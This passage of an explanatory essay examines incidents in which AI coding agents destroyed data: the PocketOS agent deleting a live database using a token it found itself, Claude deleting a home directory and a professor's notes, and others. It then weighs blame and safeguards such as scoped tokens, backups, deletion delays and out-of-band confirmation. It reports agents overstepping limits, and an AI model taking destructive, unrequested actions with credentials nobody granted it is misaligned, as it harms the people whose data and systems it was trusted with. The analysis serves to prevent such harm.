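Developers can instead test agents in situations that invite destructive actions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic safety report, gives failure rates in one such test of 25.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, a thirtyfold improvement. In a different test, the testers supplied the start of the model's response. Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18 to 25 per cent of those cases, compared with 40 to 48 per cent for Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS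 case, so the improvement was only about twofold. Neither test measures how often agents act destructively in ordinary sessions, where most tasks don't invite it.

Collections of incidents don't give a rate either. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but nobody knows how many sessions produced them. A smaller concern is that Cyera sells data security products, so it has an interest in the problem. The risk also depends on what an agent can access. The same mistake can do far more harm if the agent has access to a company's live database than if it can only edit a draft.

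### Whether better agents get more access

If people give more capable agents wider permissions, the agents' errors could become rarer but more harmful. This seems likely, but the evidence is anecdotal. The developer in the July case gave Opus 5 direct access to a live database and permission to fix it. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's newer users have a wider range of experience than the engineers it originally served, and that some let an agent do most of the work.

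Writing for Prisma, Will Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that managing a database is hard and that people should be able to hand the job to an agent safely. Many users presumably agree, and an agent can't manage a live database without some power to change it.

The PocketOS incident is weaker evidence of growing trust than it first appears. Crane stresses that the company was using what he considered the best model on the market, but he never meant to give it the token, which the agent found itself. A less capable agent might have stopped at the credential mismatch, or found the token and failed to write a valid request. The September agent similarly wrote a new script when the existing one could not do the job. A capable agent can therefore gain wider permissions in practice even if nobody grants them, because it can use more of the credentials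 and tools within its reach.

However, newer models take fewer destructive actions in Anthropic's tests, and a small model such as Haiku 4.5 can cause trouble with only a web form. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need records of how much access people give each model and how often the model causes damage with that access.

### The dispute over blame

Crane puts most of the blame on Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop destructive commands, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules. Crane concludes that rules in a prompt are only advice, and that the systems an agent connects to have to enforce the limits. The wording of one rule supports his conclusion. The agent later said it had broken a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so the rule's wording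 didn't cover it, even though its intent did.

Railway replies that the request had a valid token and that its customers' automated scripts had always relied on such requests taking effect. It also disputes Crane's claim that customers can't restrict its tokens. Abdelwahab says that Railway offers tokens with narrower access, but that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway did not make the choice of tokens clear and that the easiest option gave too much access.

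Railway's position is harder to defend on the deletion itself. Users could undo a volume deletion made in its dashboard for 48 hours, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway's staff knew this. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, an employee explained the difference to a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API, and Tom's Hardware interprets Railway's blog post as an admission of some responsibility.

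Madden blames the tools more broadly, calling such losses "tool failures" rather than agent failures. Madden says the new version of Prisma has no reset command and needs no spare database, which would have prevented the July loss in the form it took. Madden is also advertising the new version, but the argument is reasonable, because a tool that empties whatever database it is given was a hazard before agents started using it.

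Others blame the users. Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the PocketOS loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to the live system. By Crane's account, nobody made that decision, although somebody left a powerful token in a file the agent could read. In sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one Railway customer thought others would be fine as long as they did not do the same, while another worried about how much Railway's tokens could do. Reddit users criticised the September developer for having no remote backup.

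These explanations are compatible, because the PocketOS deletion needed several failures at once. It would not have happened if the agent had asked first, if it had not found the token, or if the token had covered only web addresses. With a 48-hour delay, Crane could have reversed it in minutes. The agent still made the original mistake by using a credential nobody had given it to do something nobody had requested. But whoever deserves most of the blame, it makes sense to start with the tools, because Railway could protect all its customers with one change, while each user would otherwise have to discover the danger separately.

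### Permissions, backups and delays

Safeguards can reduce the cost of an error without making the agent any more accurate. In the earlier example, suppose backups let the owner recover from 99 in 100 of agent B's destructive errors, at £200 per recovery. B's average loss per session falls from £20.10 to about £0.34, which is less than agent A's.

Narrow permissions make some errors harmless. Railway's tokens can cover an account, a workspace or a single project, and a customer can limit a project token to one environment. If the token had worked only in staging, the agent's request would have failed. But PocketOS used the token to manage web addresses, probably including those of its live service, so limiting it to one environment might not have been enough. Crane also wants limits on what a token can do, so that a token made for managing web addresses cannot delete a volume.

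An agent testing a safeguard needs narrow permissions too. In August, Claude deleted a developer's 700-gigabyte home directory while testing protections against deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. A test account with no access to real files would have contained the damage.

Backups work best when the agent cannot reach them. On 4 November, Claude was asked to renumber pages and deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that Baude recovered them only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions that Claude could not access. The September developer's file history, by contrast, was inside the project that the script was deleting.

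A second copy with the same provider may be lost along with the original. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of a fund worth $124 billion. Copies in another region did not prevent the loss, but the fund also had a backup with a different company. Backups can fail too, as TV4 discovered, and the only way to be sure that one works is to practise restoring from it.

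Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been enough. But the agent deleted the database on a Friday afternoon, and a company that did not check until Monday morning would have been too late. The delay also covers only deletions made through the system that enforces it. It would not have covered the September script, which erased files directly from a disk, or the July tool, which emptied tables without deleting the database itself.

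A delay can also make a successful deletion look like a failure. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, volumes awaiting removal still appeared in the list, so another Railway user, meirelon, kept repeating deletions that had already worked. An agent could easily make the same mistake, or decide it needed a more forceful command. The list should show when a volume is due to be deleted.

### Human confirmation

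Asking a person to confirm an action can prevent harm if the agent can't give the confirmation itself. An agent that runs commands can often answer an "Are you sure?" prompt as easily as it wrote the command. Crane therefore suggests requiring approval through a separate channel, such as a text message.

A person may also approve by habit. Suppose an agent asks for permission 50 times a day, and one request in 5,000 is destructive. The user sees a destructive request about once every 100 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. If the user by then reads only one request in ten, they will catch about one destructive request in ten. Marcin Gasperowicz (2026), in *Pretty please won't stop your agent from deleting production. Here's what will*, lists permission pop-ups among the standard responses that miss the problem. The post promotes a competing product, but the arithmetic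 here supports its criticism of pop-ups.

Confirmations are more useful when they are rare. If backups and delays cover the reversible actions, the harness can require confirmation only for the rest, and a user who gets two requests a week has time to read both.

The request also has to show facts that could expose the agent's mistake. At PocketOS, a message asking to "delete the staging volume" would have repeated the agent's false belief, and a careful person might have approved it. That person would have been much less likely to approve the deletion if a message from Railway had said that the volume held the live database. For the September script, the user would have needed to see that the list of files to delete included the live project, because the command looked like a routine clean-up.

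Some actions can't be undone by restoring an earlier version. After an agent sends a false statement to the police, the only remedy is to ask them to disregard it, so a person needs to read the statement before the agent sends it.
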